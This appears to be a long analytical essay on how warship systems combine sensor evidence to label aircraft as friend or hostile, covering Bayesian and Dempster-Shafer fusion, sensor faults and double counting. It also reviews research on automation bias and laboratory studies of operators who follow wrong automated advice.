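The aircraft is now probably a friend, at 81 percent, and the probability that it is hostile falls to 17 percent. A system that has not detected the fault still uses the old matrix and reports a 67 percent probability that the aircraft is hostile, so it would display "hostile" under the loss table for a period of tension. With the correct reliability figure, it would display "assumed friend", because the expected loss from that label would be 17, against 83 for "hostile".

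Even a much smaller fault would matter, because a silent aircraft is as likely to be friendly as hostile once friends fail to reply 12.5 percent of the time. If the interrogator stops working, every aircraft is silent and silence carries no information. The system should then rely only on the aircraft's approach, which gives an 88 percent probability that it is a friend.

The arithmetic is already correct, so doing it more carefully would not reveal the fault. *Classification of Uncertainty Sources for Reliable Bayesian Estimation* describes a similar weakness in filters of the kind used in tracking. Such a filter gives a figure for the uncertainty of its estimate, which users may accept without question, but the figure is accurate only if the filter meets requirements that are often strict.

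A ship could look for the fault by checking whether known friendly aircraft answer. If Link 16 has identified ten friends nearby and six of them do not answer, the 5 percent figure is almost certainly wrong. If failures were independent and occurred at that rate, six or more of the ten would fail to answer about three times in a million. The check is much weaker when only one or two known friends are in range, and it cannot detect a fault that affects only the aircraft being identified.

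In *Monitoring of reliability in Bayesian identification*, Krüger and Kratzke (2009) considered what an operator needs to judge how far to rely on such a result. They concluded that existing measures covered only some aspects of reliability, and they proposed their own set. The posterior alone could not be enough, because in this example the fault has distorted it.

### Where the priors and reliability figures come from

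Intelligence staff would normally estimate the priors, and an error in them can also change the result. If hostile aircraft make up 1 percent of the traffic instead of 5, and friends 84 percent, the posterior probability that the aircraft in the original example is hostile drops from 67 percent to 28. The two clues together are 40 times as probable from a hostile aircraft as from a friend, but friends would then outnumber hostile aircraft 84 to 1, so the aircraft is more likely to be a friend than hostile.

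Stroscher and Schneider (2000) were more reassuring in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*. They worked for IABG, a German company that had helped to develop the standard, and examined how much imprecise figures affect the outcome. They called the result satisfactory and saw no problem as long as the sensors were known and contributed something to identification. Their paper gives no numbers for this test, so it does not show how large an error the process can tolerate. The prior does matter less when the evidence is very strong. If the clues had been 4,000 times as probable from a hostile aircraft, even the lower prior would have given a posterior of about 98 percent.

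Ralston calls obtaining reliability figures for the sensors the most critical step and probably the most difficult. A sensor's performance depends on range and may also depend on the aircraft's height and the viewing angle, and he doubts that any measurement programme could cover all the combinations. As a stopgap, he suggests using the consensus of a panel of experts. A matrix filled with these estimates looks as precise as one based on trials, and the calculation uses both in the same way.

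Stroscher and Schneider found with their own prototype that live data do not behave as the specifications suggest, and that the settings need intensive periods of testing. The settings also have to suit the system's users, and *User-oriented Bayesian identification and its configuration* (Krüger and Ziegler, 2008) proposes a way to configure the IDCP around them.

### Counting the same evidence twice

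Multiplying likelihoods is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the aircraft's identity. Among friendly aircraft, for example, those that fail to reply should be no more likely than the rest to make a threatening approach.

That may not hold for the silent aircraft. A friend with battle damage may have lost its transponder and may also be flying straight home, towards the ship. Suppose 80 percent of silent friends fly straight towards the ship, compared with 30 percent of all friends. The posterior for friend then rises from 27 percent to 49, slightly ahead of hostile at 46. The original likelihoods were correct, but the system should not have multiplied them as if the aircraft's silence and its approach were unrelated.

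Data links create a more direct form of the problem. Suppose a second ship receives the first ship's "no valid reply", includes it in its own report on the track and sends that report back. If the first ship's software treats the report as new evidence, it multiplies by the figures for silence a second time. Without any new information about the aircraft, the posterior probability of hostile rises from 67 percent to 89 percent, and that of friend falls from 27 percent to under 2 percent.

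The second ship might instead send its own challenge and also receive no reply. If the aircraft has the wrong key, both challenges will fail for the same reason, so the two measurements are not independent. The second silence would help to rule out a fault in the first ship's interrogator, but it would provide almost no information about a fault in the aircraft. In Bodenmüller's account, the software multiplies vectors of the same type whether they come from the ship's own sensors or from other units. Multiplying the vectors from two silences with a common cause would exaggerate the evidence.

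The contents list of NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009), a since-replaced edition of STANAG 4162, includes a chapter on fusion options for dependent sources. Any such option needs information about where a report came from. Ralston says that a system can easily include the correlation between two sensors once it is known, but he assumes in his examples that it is negligible and lists partial correlation as a subject for further research.

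Independent sources of evidence are valuable even when each one is mediocre. Ralston added three more invented sources to his four: whether the aircraft keeps to the airspace rules, where it came from, and whether it has done anything hostile. With settings that catch half of the hostile aircraft, the share of friends wrongly labelled hostile fell from about 1 percent to about 0.2 percent. He got this improvement by assuming that all seven sources were independent.

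### Checking for conflict

A posterior can fail to show that sources disagree, because two sources that strongly support opposite conclusions may cancel out and leave the same probabilities as two that provide little evidence. Bodenmüller's design therefore compares the mapped vectors in pairs before combining them.

The software applies three tests to each pair of sources. The first checks for an identity that one source makes very likely and the other very unlikely. The second checks for two different identities, each strongly favoured by one source. The third calculates an overall distance between the two sources' vectors and flags the pair if it exceeds a set limit. After combining the sources, the software also compares the combined result with the prior. It summarises the conflicts on the display or alerts the operator.

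In the silent-aircraft example, the comparison with the prior would probably trigger an alert. The evidence from the silence and the approach, scaled so that the values for all the labels add up to 1, gives hostile 94 percent, while the prior gives it 5 percent. The alert would be useful if the interrogator was faulty, but a real attacker would trigger it too, because the prior for hostile is low and the evidence for it is strong. The officer therefore couldn't tell from the alert alone what had caused it.

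Operators can sometimes resolve a conflict themselves. Bodenmüller's system also identifies ships, using the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a civil radio system in which vessels broadcast their name, position and registration. If there is no intelligence database on board, the software reads the country code in the ship's number and looks up which side that country is on. Anyone can falsify these broadcasts, so the software compares them with stored information. When it finds a serious discrepancy, the operator can exclude the AIS data or declare the vessel a spoofing target. The system then uses different mapping values or assigns a special identity.

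Stroscher and Schneider claimed that their process reliably detects such complex situations, but they published no detection or false-alarm rates. Even a reliable test for conflict would miss a fault shared by two sources, because it compares sources with one another and those two would agree.

### What is lost when a ship sends only its label

On Link 16 and the newer Link 22, ships usually exchange the finished identity. Bodenmüller objects that the receiving ship then cannot tell what the identity is based on. "Hostile" might mean a posterior of 67 percent or 99.9 percent, and it might be based on a silent transponder or a pilot's sighting. The label also depends on the sender's priors and loss table, so two ships with the same evidence can show different labels.

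A ship that receives only the label "hostile" also cannot recover the evidence behind it. If the first ship discovers that its interrogator was faulty, the second has no figure for the aircraft's silence to correct. It can keep or discard the label, but it cannot work out that the approach alone would have made the aircraft a probable friend.

Ships can instead exchange likelihood vectors before interpreting them. Each ship can then apply the same priors, or its own if it is in a different area, and choose a label using the loss table its commander has approved. This need not use much link capacity. Stroscher and Schneider point out that every possible sensor output corresponds to a predefined vector, so a ship can send a short reference to the vector instead of all its numbers.

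Sharing likelihoods alone does not prevent double counting. Two identical likelihood vectors could be two observations or one observation that arrived by two routes, and the receiver must be able to distinguish these cases. Sharing likelihoods also does not correct the error when the system attaches a reply to the wrong track.

### Dempster-Shafer combination

Bayes' theorem needs a probability for every identity, even when the evidence cannot separate them. A ship might detect a radar that both sides carry on their fighters. As Peri explains, a Bayesian system would spread the weight of that evidence evenly over the possible types. Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statistician Arthur Dempster and the mathematician Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, assigns the weight to the group of possible types without specifying how it is divided among them.

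Suppose that the radar signal puts a weight of 0.7 on the group "friend or hostile" and leaves 0.3 on "any identity". A second source puts 0.6 on "neutral or hostile" and leaves 0.4 on "any identity". Dempster's rule multiplies each weight from the first source by each weight from the second and gives the product to whatever the two groups have in common:

m(A) = Σ m1(B) × m2(C) / (1 − K)

The sum covers all pairs of groups B and C whose overlap is A. K is the total weight of the pairs with no overlap, and the rule discards this conflicting weight and scales up the rest. In this example every pair overlaps, so K is 0. Hostile is the only identity in both "friend or hostile" and "neutral or hostile", so it receives 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. Friend receives no weight of its own but belongs to groups with a total weight of 0.40.

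The result is a range for each identity. The lower end, called belief, counts only the weight that points to that identity alone, and the upper end, called plausibility, counts all the weight compatible with it. The range is 0.42 to 1 for hostile and 0 to 0.40 for friend. Unlike a single posterior, the width of a range shows how much the sensor data leave undecided. However, an officer still has to decide how to act when the range for hostile is as wide as 0.42 to 1.

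The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh raised a famous objection to Dempster's rule. Two doctors examine a patient. One is 99 percent sure of meningitis and allows 1 percent for a brain tumour, while the other is 99 percent sure of concussion and also allows 1 percent for a tumour. A tumour is the only diagnosis to which both give any weight. The rule discards the 99.99 percent of the combined weight that conflicts, which makes a tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

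The equivalent in air defence would be one sensor that gives friend 0.99 and neutral 0.01, and another that gives hostile 0.99 and neutral 0.01. The rule would label the aircraft neutral with certainty. Bayesian multiplication would do the same with those numbers, so switching methods would not solve the problem. The problem arises because each sensor gives one identity a probability of zero, which rules it out whatever the other sensor reports. If each sensor instead gives that identity 0.001 and lowers its highest probability to 0.989, multiplication gives about 48 percent friend, 48 percent hostile and 5 percent neutral, which describes the disagreement much better. A conflict test would also have caught the original case, provided someone acted on the result.

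Peri compared the two methods in simulation, using an example from a textbook. Four types of target each transmitted in one of two modes, and the ranges of their signals overlapped. The Bayesian classifier performed well when the signals matched the distributions it was designed for and lost accuracy when they did not. It generally did better than the Dempster-Shafer classifier, except in one of the mismatched cases.

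However, when the weights were assigned differently, the two methods performed equally well on average if the assumptions were right, and Dempster-Shafer did slightly better if they were wrong. The result therefore depends partly on choices the designer makes before any data arrive. The comparison also covered only the type of target. It did not separate friends from enemies or weigh the consequences of errors, so it cannot show which method would mislabel fewer friendly aircraft.

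### Identification by written rules

In the oldest approach, commanders write rules that link particular combinations of evidence to a label or an action. In Ralston's example, a crew may engage only if visual identification or a sensor that recognises aircraft types indicates that an aircraft is hostile, and neither IFF nor the command network indicates that it is a friend.

A commander can read such a rule, approve it and know in advance what the system will do. An operator who doubts a label can check which condition produced it. The rule can also perform almost as well as the best possible one. On Ralston's invented sensor figures, it would label 56 percent of hostile aircraft and 1.7 percent of friendly aircraft as hostile. His procedure for finding the best possible rule gives 56 percent and 1.6 percent.

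The rule's weakness is that it doesn't adapt when circumstances change. If 990 of 1,000 aircraft were friendly, it would label about 17 friends and between 5 and 6 of the 10 hostile aircraft as hostile, so roughly three in four of its targets would be friends. Ralston's method would raise its threshold automatically if someone updated the prior, whereas someone has to notice that a written rule no longer suits the situation and rewrite it. Finding a good new rule by discussion alone could be difficult, because his four sensors have 54 possible combinations of readings and there are about 10^16 ways to divide these between "hostile" and "friend".

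A rule can also depend on unstated assumptions about reliability. If one of its conditions for engaging is "IFF does not indicate a friend", the rule assumes a working interrogator. With a faulty one, every friendly aircraft in range would meet that condition, just as a fault distorted the posterior in the Bayesian example.

Strict limits on errors can also leave the crew to identify many aircraft themselves. Ralston considered a system that could assign firm labels only while keeping both kinds of serious error, friends labelled hostile and hostile aircraft labelled friends, below 1 percent. With mediocre sensors, the system met the limit but left a large share of aircraft without a firm label.

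Bodenmüller's system combines the approaches by using the loss table first, then applying rules when the expected losses of different labels are too close to choose between them.

### Published designs and systems in service

Much of the public literature on the IDCP comes from companies that help develop or sell it. Stroscher and Schneider built an experimental system for a German control and reporting centre, a ground station that directs air defence. They ran it on simulated and live data and also installed it at NATO's agency for command and control systems. They reported operational benefits but gave no figures for correct and incorrect labels.

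Bodenmüller states that the standard process already runs in airborne reconnaissance systems and in several naval and ground-based air defence systems, though he names none of them. He says the results met military operators' expectations and followed their identification doctrine, but that military restrictions prevent him from publishing significant simulation or real results. This is reasonable evidence that Bayesian identification is used outside the laboratory, but it does not show how often the labels are right. Operators' expectations are a weak test of accuracy, since operators may share any mistaken assumptions built into the system.

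The older public evidence suggests that American systems relied on rules. Ralston referred in 1999 to the identification rules built into Aegis and Patriot, and offered his method as a way to study, supplement or replace them. He described the procedures of the time as rigid and based on unvalidated assumptions about sensor performance. His paper does not establish that Aegis ever used his calculation, and his description may not fit the software on ships today.

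Dempster-Shafer combination has also been used operationally. Peri cites the second version of CANEWS, a Canadian Navy system that detects and identifies radar signals. He also describes a US testbed in which his laboratory compared both methods, but that was a research project.

The distinction between rule-based and Bayesian systems matters when investigators or psychologists study how operators treat a label. A rule-based system may display "hostile" because an aircraft has met a written list of conditions, while a Bayesian system may display the same word based on a probability and a loss table. An experiment that shows participants a percentage does not necessarily reproduce either display.

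### Learned classifiers

Designers have also begun to add classifiers that learn from examples. In Bodenmüller's system, a neural network works alongside model-based recognition to identify objects in daylight and infrared camera images. The network outputs a probability for each type of platform, such as fighter or helicopter. The software uses these probabilities directly as a likelihood vector in the fusion process, without a source probability matrix.

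That shortcut works only if the classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90 percent of the time when it reports 0.9. But a network can report 0.99 on images that it classifies correctly only 80 percent of the time. The fusion process would then use odds of 99 to 1 where 4 to 1 would be correct, and one camera could outweigh several sensors with calibrated scores.

Even a well-calibrated classifier score usually has a prior built into it, which comes from the mix of aircraft in the training images. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of fighters and airliners gives an image a well-calibrated score of 0.9 for fighter. The image is then nine times as probable from a fighter as from an airliner. If 90 percent of the training images had shown fighters, the same score would mean that the image added no evidence, because the probability of a fighter was already 0.9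 without it. Software that multiplies the score by its own prior therefore counts the expected mix of aircraft twice. It can avoid this by first dividing each type's score by that type's share of the training images.

Bodenmüller's paper discusses neither calibration nor the training mix, so it is unclear whether the system makes these corrections. The same difficulty can arise without machine learning. Some airborne radars that track moving vehicles and ships report a type with a single probability, such as 0.7. Bodenmüller's software assigns that probability to the reported type and divides the remaining 0.3 equally among the other types. If the radar sends no probability, the software uses one based on experience or analysis.

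It is unclear from public sources how widely navies have since deployed learned classifiers to identify aircraft, or how well calibrated those classifiers are. A navy could measure calibration by collecting images of known aircraft and comparing the classifier's confidence scores with how often it is right. It would need to repeat the test in haze, at long range and with each new camera, because a classifier that is well calibrated on clear images may be overconfident on poor ones.

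## Theories of why operators defer, and when deferring is right

An officer who sees a track labelled "hostile" can accept the label or spend some of the remaining time checking it. Accepting it is reasonable when the label is more likely to be right than any check the officer could finish in time. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people use unreliable alarms, describes a similar standard from Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), who judge misuse and disuse by whether the automation or the operator is more accurate.

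The standard is about which source to believe. The decision to fire also depends on how much harm each mistake would do, so a label can be the best evidence on the ship and still be too weak to justify firing.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, describes how well a detector tells two kinds of event apart. Suppose that an automated aid gives each track a score for how hostile it looks and displays "hostile" when the score passes a threshold. Hostile tracks score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. The aid's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is the cut-off's distance from the midpoint between them, and a higher c means that the aid needs more evidence before it displays "hostile". Both can be calculated from two rates:

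d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, the share of hostile tracks that the aid labels hostile. F is the false alarm rate, the share of non-hostile tracks that it labels hostile. The function z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Raising the sensitivity requires better sensors or processing, whereas changing the threshold requires only a new setting.

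In this invented example, an aid labels 95 percent of hostile tracks and 5 percent of all other tracks as hostile, which gives a sensitivity of 3.29 and a threshold of zero. If 1 percent of tracks are hostile, 10,000 tracks include 100 hostile ones. The aid labels 95 of these as hostile, along with 495 of the other 9,900. Only 95 of its 590 hostile labels, or about 16 percent, are right.

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, work through the same figures for an airport security scanner and explain why people find the answer difficult. A security officer may not know how rare threats are, may forget to allow for it, or may confuse the chance of an alarm when there is a threat, 95 percent, with the chance of a threat when there is an alarm, 16 percent. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because the aid in the example is right on about 95 percent of tracks, but an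 aid that never displayed "hostile" would be right on about 99 percent.

Moving the threshold changes these figures without making the aid any more sensitive:

| Threshold, c | Hostile tracks labelled hostile (of 100) | Other tracks labelled hostile (of 9,900) | Hostile labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.68 | 99 | about 1,660 | 6% |
| 0 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.93 | 76 | about 50 | 61% |

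With the highest threshold, most hostile labels are right, but the aid misses 24 attackers instead of 5. To catch 95 percent of attackers and be right in 95 percent of its hostile labels, the aid would need a sensitivity of about 4.9, close to the value of 5 that Schuler describes as nearly perfect.

The problem affects any alarm for a rare event. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, point out that even a sensitive warning system for cars with a low false alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming. Operators who hear many false alarms may start to ignore all alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, cite work by Sorkin and Woods showing that a person with an aid may do better than a person alone only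 if the false alarm rate is fairly low.

The 16 percent applies to an aid that does not account for how rare attackers are. A Bayesian system of the kind described earlier already includes that rarity in its prior, so an officer who trusted its label less for the same reason would be counting it twice. To judge a label, officers therefore need to know which kind of system produced it.

### What a check adds

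Suppose that a second source has the same hit and false alarm rates as the aid, and that its errors are independent of the aid's. If it also indicates that the track is hostile, the probability rises from 16 percent to 78.5 percent:

(0.95² × 0.01) / (0.95² × 0.01 + 0.05² × 0.99) = 0.785

If the second source disagrees with the first, the probability falls back to 1 percent, where it stood before either reported. If the first two agree, a third independent source that also agrees would raise the probability to almost 99 percent.

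Having more people check the same data leaves the probability at 16 percent. An officer who asks a colleague to read the label from another console can find out whether they misread the screen, but not whether the label is right. Calling another ship may not help either if that ship received its label over the network. A fighter pilot who sees the aircraft provides much better evidence, because a fault in the ship's interrogator cannot affect what the pilot sees.

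Some checks are independent but too weak to overrule the aid. Suppose an officer judging by speed and course alone would pick out 70 percent of hostile tracks and wrongly pick out 30 percent of the others, which is a sensitivity of 1.05. If the officer weights each source by its sensitivity, the combined sensitivity is √(3.29² + 1.05²), or 3.45, slightly better than the aid's 3.29. If the officer weights both sources equally, it is (3.29 + 1.05) / √2, or 3.07, which is worse than relying on the aid alone.

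Schuler lists both methods among the strategies in the research literature, along with following the more accurate source. Few people can calculate a weighted average in their heads while an aircraft approaches. Deferring to a much better system may be the best practical choice for an officer who has only a weak way to check it.

Checks also take time, and a radio call that takes two minutes doesn't help a captain who must decide in one. Schuler cites work by Allendoerfer and colleagues that treats checking as a separate decision, because the operator has to judge whether it is worth the delay before judging whether the alarm is true.

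### Acting on an alarm and relying on its absence

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, the psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system gives a warning, and reliance means not acting when it gives none. Excessive compliance leads to commission errors, and excessive reliance leads to omission errors.

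An officer can have good reason to treat a hostile label and its absence differently. In the example, a hostile label is wrong about five times in six, so it needs checking. Only about one in 1,900 of the tracks without that label is hostile, and the crew could not investigate all 9,410 of them anyway. An officer who checked every hostile label and left most other tracks alone would be using the aid sensibly, despite missing some of the five attackers among those other tracks.

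Schuler reports mixed evidence on whether compliance and reliance are fully separate. If they were, false alarms would reduce only compliance and missed threats would reduce only reliance. In one experiment by Dixon and colleagues (2007), missed events affected only reliance, but false alarms affected both. Perhaps people notice a false alarm more easily than a miss and then lose confidence in the whole system.

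The distinction also fits a simple alarm better than a warship's display. An officer who holds fire because a track is marked "friend" is following an explicit label, although to an observer this looks like relying on the absence of an alarm.

### Why an officer might not check

Suppose the system wrongly labels an airliner hostile, and the officer accepts the label without looking at a nearby console that shows the aircraft climbing along an airway. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this kind of deference, which imply different remedies.

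The officer may defer to the system because other tasks take up their attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of complacency, meaning insufficient monitoring of automation, and found that it occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. If this explanation is right, errors should increase as the officer takes on more tasks and decrease when someone else takes over some of them, whatever the officer believes about the system. But divided attention cannot explain every case. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), cited in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), found automation bias even when people had only one task, such as looking for cancer on a scan.

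Another explanation, from Mosier and colleagues' (1998) study of airline pilots, is that people use the automated output as a shortcut to save effort. Skitka and colleagues (2000) developed this view and attributed the bias to limits on mental processing, with beliefs about the computer's authority playing little part. If they are right, officers should check the altitude less often when it is three menus away than when it is beside the label, and moving it there should help more than lecturing officers about the system's faults.

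Time pressure has similar effects but a different remedy. An officer who skips a check only because there is no time should make it when given another minute. If the officer still skips it, lack of time was not the only reason. When there is no time for any useful check, accepting the label is reasonable by the standard at the start of this section.

Operators may also defer because of trust learned from experience. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a report on the US military's use of artificial intelligence, divides trust into three kinds. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, situational trust depends on the circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience with the system. Learned trust should grow during a long run of correct labels and peak just before the first failure. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect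 Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues designed an experiment around that first failure, comparing wrong advice with missing advice.

A long run of correct labels is weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. A system that mislabels one track in 100 will get 100 in a row right about 37 percent of the time. On a quiet patrol, nearly all the labels will be for friendly and neutral aircraft, so operators can learn little from them about how far to trust a hostile label, and even less about how the system behaves when its interrogator has failed.

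Complacency may not require a conscious belief that the system is reliable. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* simulates operators with a network of simple connected units. The model reproduces the decline in monitoring, as well as the effects of varying the automation's reliability and occasionally returning control to the operator. If this kind of simple learning causes complacency, briefing operators on the system's weaknesses might help less than having them practise with a system that sometimes fails.

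### Why an officer might check and still defer

In another version of the case, the officer sees from the altitude that the aircraft is climbing but accepts the hostile label anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias and regard it as an unjustified transfer of authority to the machine. They use "weak automation bias" for accepting a label without consulting readily available contrary evidence, which they regard as a kind of negligence.

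Saving effort cannot fully explain the second officer's decision, since the officer has already made the check. The officer may think the computer knows better. Skitka and colleagues found only a weak link between believing that computers make better decisions and making commission errors, but their earlier work had found a strong link when all the relevant information was easy to see. These results are compatible if effort matters most when evidence is hard to get, and beliefs about the computer's authority matter most once people have the evidence in front of them.

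Operators may also defer because responsibility is spread too widely. On a warship, an identification operator, a supervisor and the tactical action officer may all see the same label, and each may assume that another has verified it. If so, adding people to the chain could reduce checking, and making one named person responsible for a particular check should increase it.

Operators may defer to a system that they do not trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment software could predict reoffending but still preferred to use it because it reduced the professional risk of their decisions. A naval officer might likewise find it easier to defend following the computer than overruling it. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count such deference as automation bias, because it arises from incentives and would continue even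 if the officer's trust were perfectly calibrated.

Expectation, by contrast, changes how the officer interprets the check itself. An officer who already believes that an aircraft is attacking may see an unclear altitude reading as a descent. It is reasonable to interpret unclear evidence in light of what one already knows, but treating that interpretation as independent confirmation is a mistake because it counts the original belief twice. The belief may come from the label, an intelligence warning or a colleague's shout, so the error can occur even when the automation is working perfectly. The inquiry into USS Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of an airliner raised this possibility.

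If expectation causes the error, officers who record their own assessment before seeing the label should misread the altitude less often than those who see the label first.

### Objections to the idea of automation bias

Some researchers doubt that terms such as complacency and automation bias explain anything. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that such terms can replace an explanation with a label and are hard to prove wrong. For example, an investigator may attribute a missed warning to complacency when the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning. Moray and Inagaki (2000), quoted in *Complacency* by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, object that the word serves "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Even an operator who divides attention as well as possible will miss some events, because nobody can watch every display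 at once.

Hindsight makes it harder to judge whether deferring was right. Suppose an officer's own reading of the evidence conflicted with the system's label 1,000 times, and the label was right in 800 of those cases. Always deferring would produce 200 errors and always overruling the system would produce 800, so deferring is the better of the two policies. But inquiries tend to examine only the failures, and in each of those 200 they would find an officer who had the correct evidence and ignored it.

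Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, particularly when a system is much more accurate than people or when checking its output would take unreasonably long. They answer the broader objection by limiting what counts as bias. The operator must have had access to evidence that someone with the right training could have recognised as contradicting the system. They exclude cases where this evidence was technically available but too difficult to obtain, as well as errors caused by an unreasonable workload.

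These conditions rule out many unfair accusations, but the access test is still demanding. Evidence counts as accessible if the operator could have recognised it with "optimal cognitive effort", which few people manage in a noisy compartment with two minutes to decide. After an accident, when investigators know which number on which screen mattered, almost any evidence can seem to have been accessible.

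Operators who defer because they have little confidence in their own judgement pose a harder problem. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025) in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with an AI system's help, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own earlier assessment. This improved the result 29 times and made it worse 38 times. The study did not control for the experts' confidence, so one could argue that they reasonably trusted the system more than themselves.

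Jovchevski and colleagues reply that calibration depends on the system's performance, which the user's self-confidence does not alter. This is true, but it does not show that the experts could have known how well the system performed. The 38 harmful changes show that their reliance was sometimes mistaken, not that it was unreasonable given what they knew.

Their example of a loan officer is more convincing. The officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but is not confident. A scoring system rates the applicant as high risk, and the officer knows its data include too few people with that kind of income. The officer defers anyway because the system has usually been right, and so ignores a specific reason to doubt it in this case.

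The same reasoning applies to the 1,000 conflicts. Suppose a status page had shown an interrogator fault in 150 of the 200 cases where the label was wrong, and in 50 of the 800 where it was right. The label would then be wrong in three quarters of the cases with a displayed fault. An officer who overruled the label only in those cases would make 100 errors, while one who always deferred would make 200. Always deferring would therefore be over-reliance, even though the label was right in 80 percent of the conflicts.

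### What would show bias

Researchers can answer the criticism that they judge complacency in hindsight by setting a standard for monitoring before they know the outcome. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated, and scores how much worse other patterns are. The best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, they found worse monitoring among participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable. This is better evidence of complacency than a missed warning because it is based on where people looked.

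Many experiments compare people who receive wrong advice with people who receive none. If those with the wrong advice make more errors, the advice has influenced them, but this doesn't show that they are biased, because someone who sensibly follows a system that is right 95 percent of the time will also do badly on the other 5 percent. To show bias, researchers have to count the correct advice too, and find that people did worse overall than they could have with the same information and time.

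A more direct test is to change something that should affect reliance, such as by telling officers that the interrogator has been missing replies. They should then give less weight to labels based on a missing reply. If they accept those labels as readily as before, even though they have a better check and time to use it, they are over-relying on the system. Researchers can also change something that should not affect reliance, such as whether the same advice is presented as coming from a computer or from a colleague with an equally good record. If people follow the computer more often, its accuracy cannot be the reason.

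Accident investigators usually have only one decision to examine. Recordings may show what was on each screen and who asked for it, and a reconstruction can show how long a check would have taken. This evidence can establish that an officer skipped an easy check or misread a correct display. To show that a crew habitually trusted the system too much, investigators would also need to know how often its labels had been wrong in similar conditions and whether the crew had made the same checks on days when nothing went wrong.

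## Laboratory experiments on automated advice

Experimenters can give many people the same wrong advice, change one condition at a time and count how many follow it, whereas an accident investigator has only one decision to study. Psychologists began running such experiments with simulated cockpits and later built tasks closer to telling friend from foe. Participants often followed wrong advice when they could have detected the error, but they also rejected a good deal of correct advice.

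### Students with a fallible cockpit aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people with and without a computer aid. The details come from Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*. Eighty students "flew" eight trials of just over eight minutes each on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

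The trials contained 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of them and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events for which it gave no prompt (omission errors), while students without an aid missed 3 percent of the same events. Students followed the wrong instructions 65 percent of the time (commission errors). Only one student followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

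Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported these percentages as a warning about modern cockpits. The full scores are kinder to the aid:

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
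| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka does not report separately how unaided students scored on the six events for which the aid gave wrong instructions, but her totals imply that they got almost all of them right. Students with the aid therefore got about 11 more ordinary events right than students without it, but about 6 fewer of the 12 events on which the aid failed. At those rates, an aid that failed on about 20 percent of events instead of 12 percent would have brought no overall gain, unless students relied on it less after seeing it fail more often.

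A student who ignored the gauges and obeyed every prompt would have scored 88, almost the same as the actual average. The students failed to act correctly on about five of the good prompts and caught between five and six of the failures, so they were not obeying blindly. They could have caught more, since the unaided students caught nearly all of the same failures while doing the same tasks. The experiment is therefore fairly strong evidence of over-reliance, even though the aid improved the total score.

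The totals also give every event equal weight. An air-defence commander who considers firing on an airliner much worse than an oversight might reject an aid that prevents 11 oversights but adds four wrong attacks.

On average, students estimated that the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent for both its alerts and its instructions. A belief that it was nearly perfect therefore does not explain why they obeyed it. Those who felt that it took over responsibility for watching the gauges tended to make more errors of both kinds. The relation between errors and perceived reliability is unclear, because Skitka writes that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in her table, as labelled, show the opposite. The aid freed little attention for other work, since students who had it tracked the moving target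 no better than those without it and found the session just as difficult.

### Pilots and a false fire warning

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. While preparing the pilots, the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

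These pilots knew the right rule and did not apply it, so teaching them the rule again would probably have helped little. However, some pilots may make this mistake even without much automation. In a separate study that Aviation Today mentions, 25 percent of pilots with a paper checklist shut down an engine, compared with 75 percent of crews whose equipment sensed the fault automatically. If the two groups faced the same situation, automation tripled the shutdown rate but did not account for all the shutdowns.

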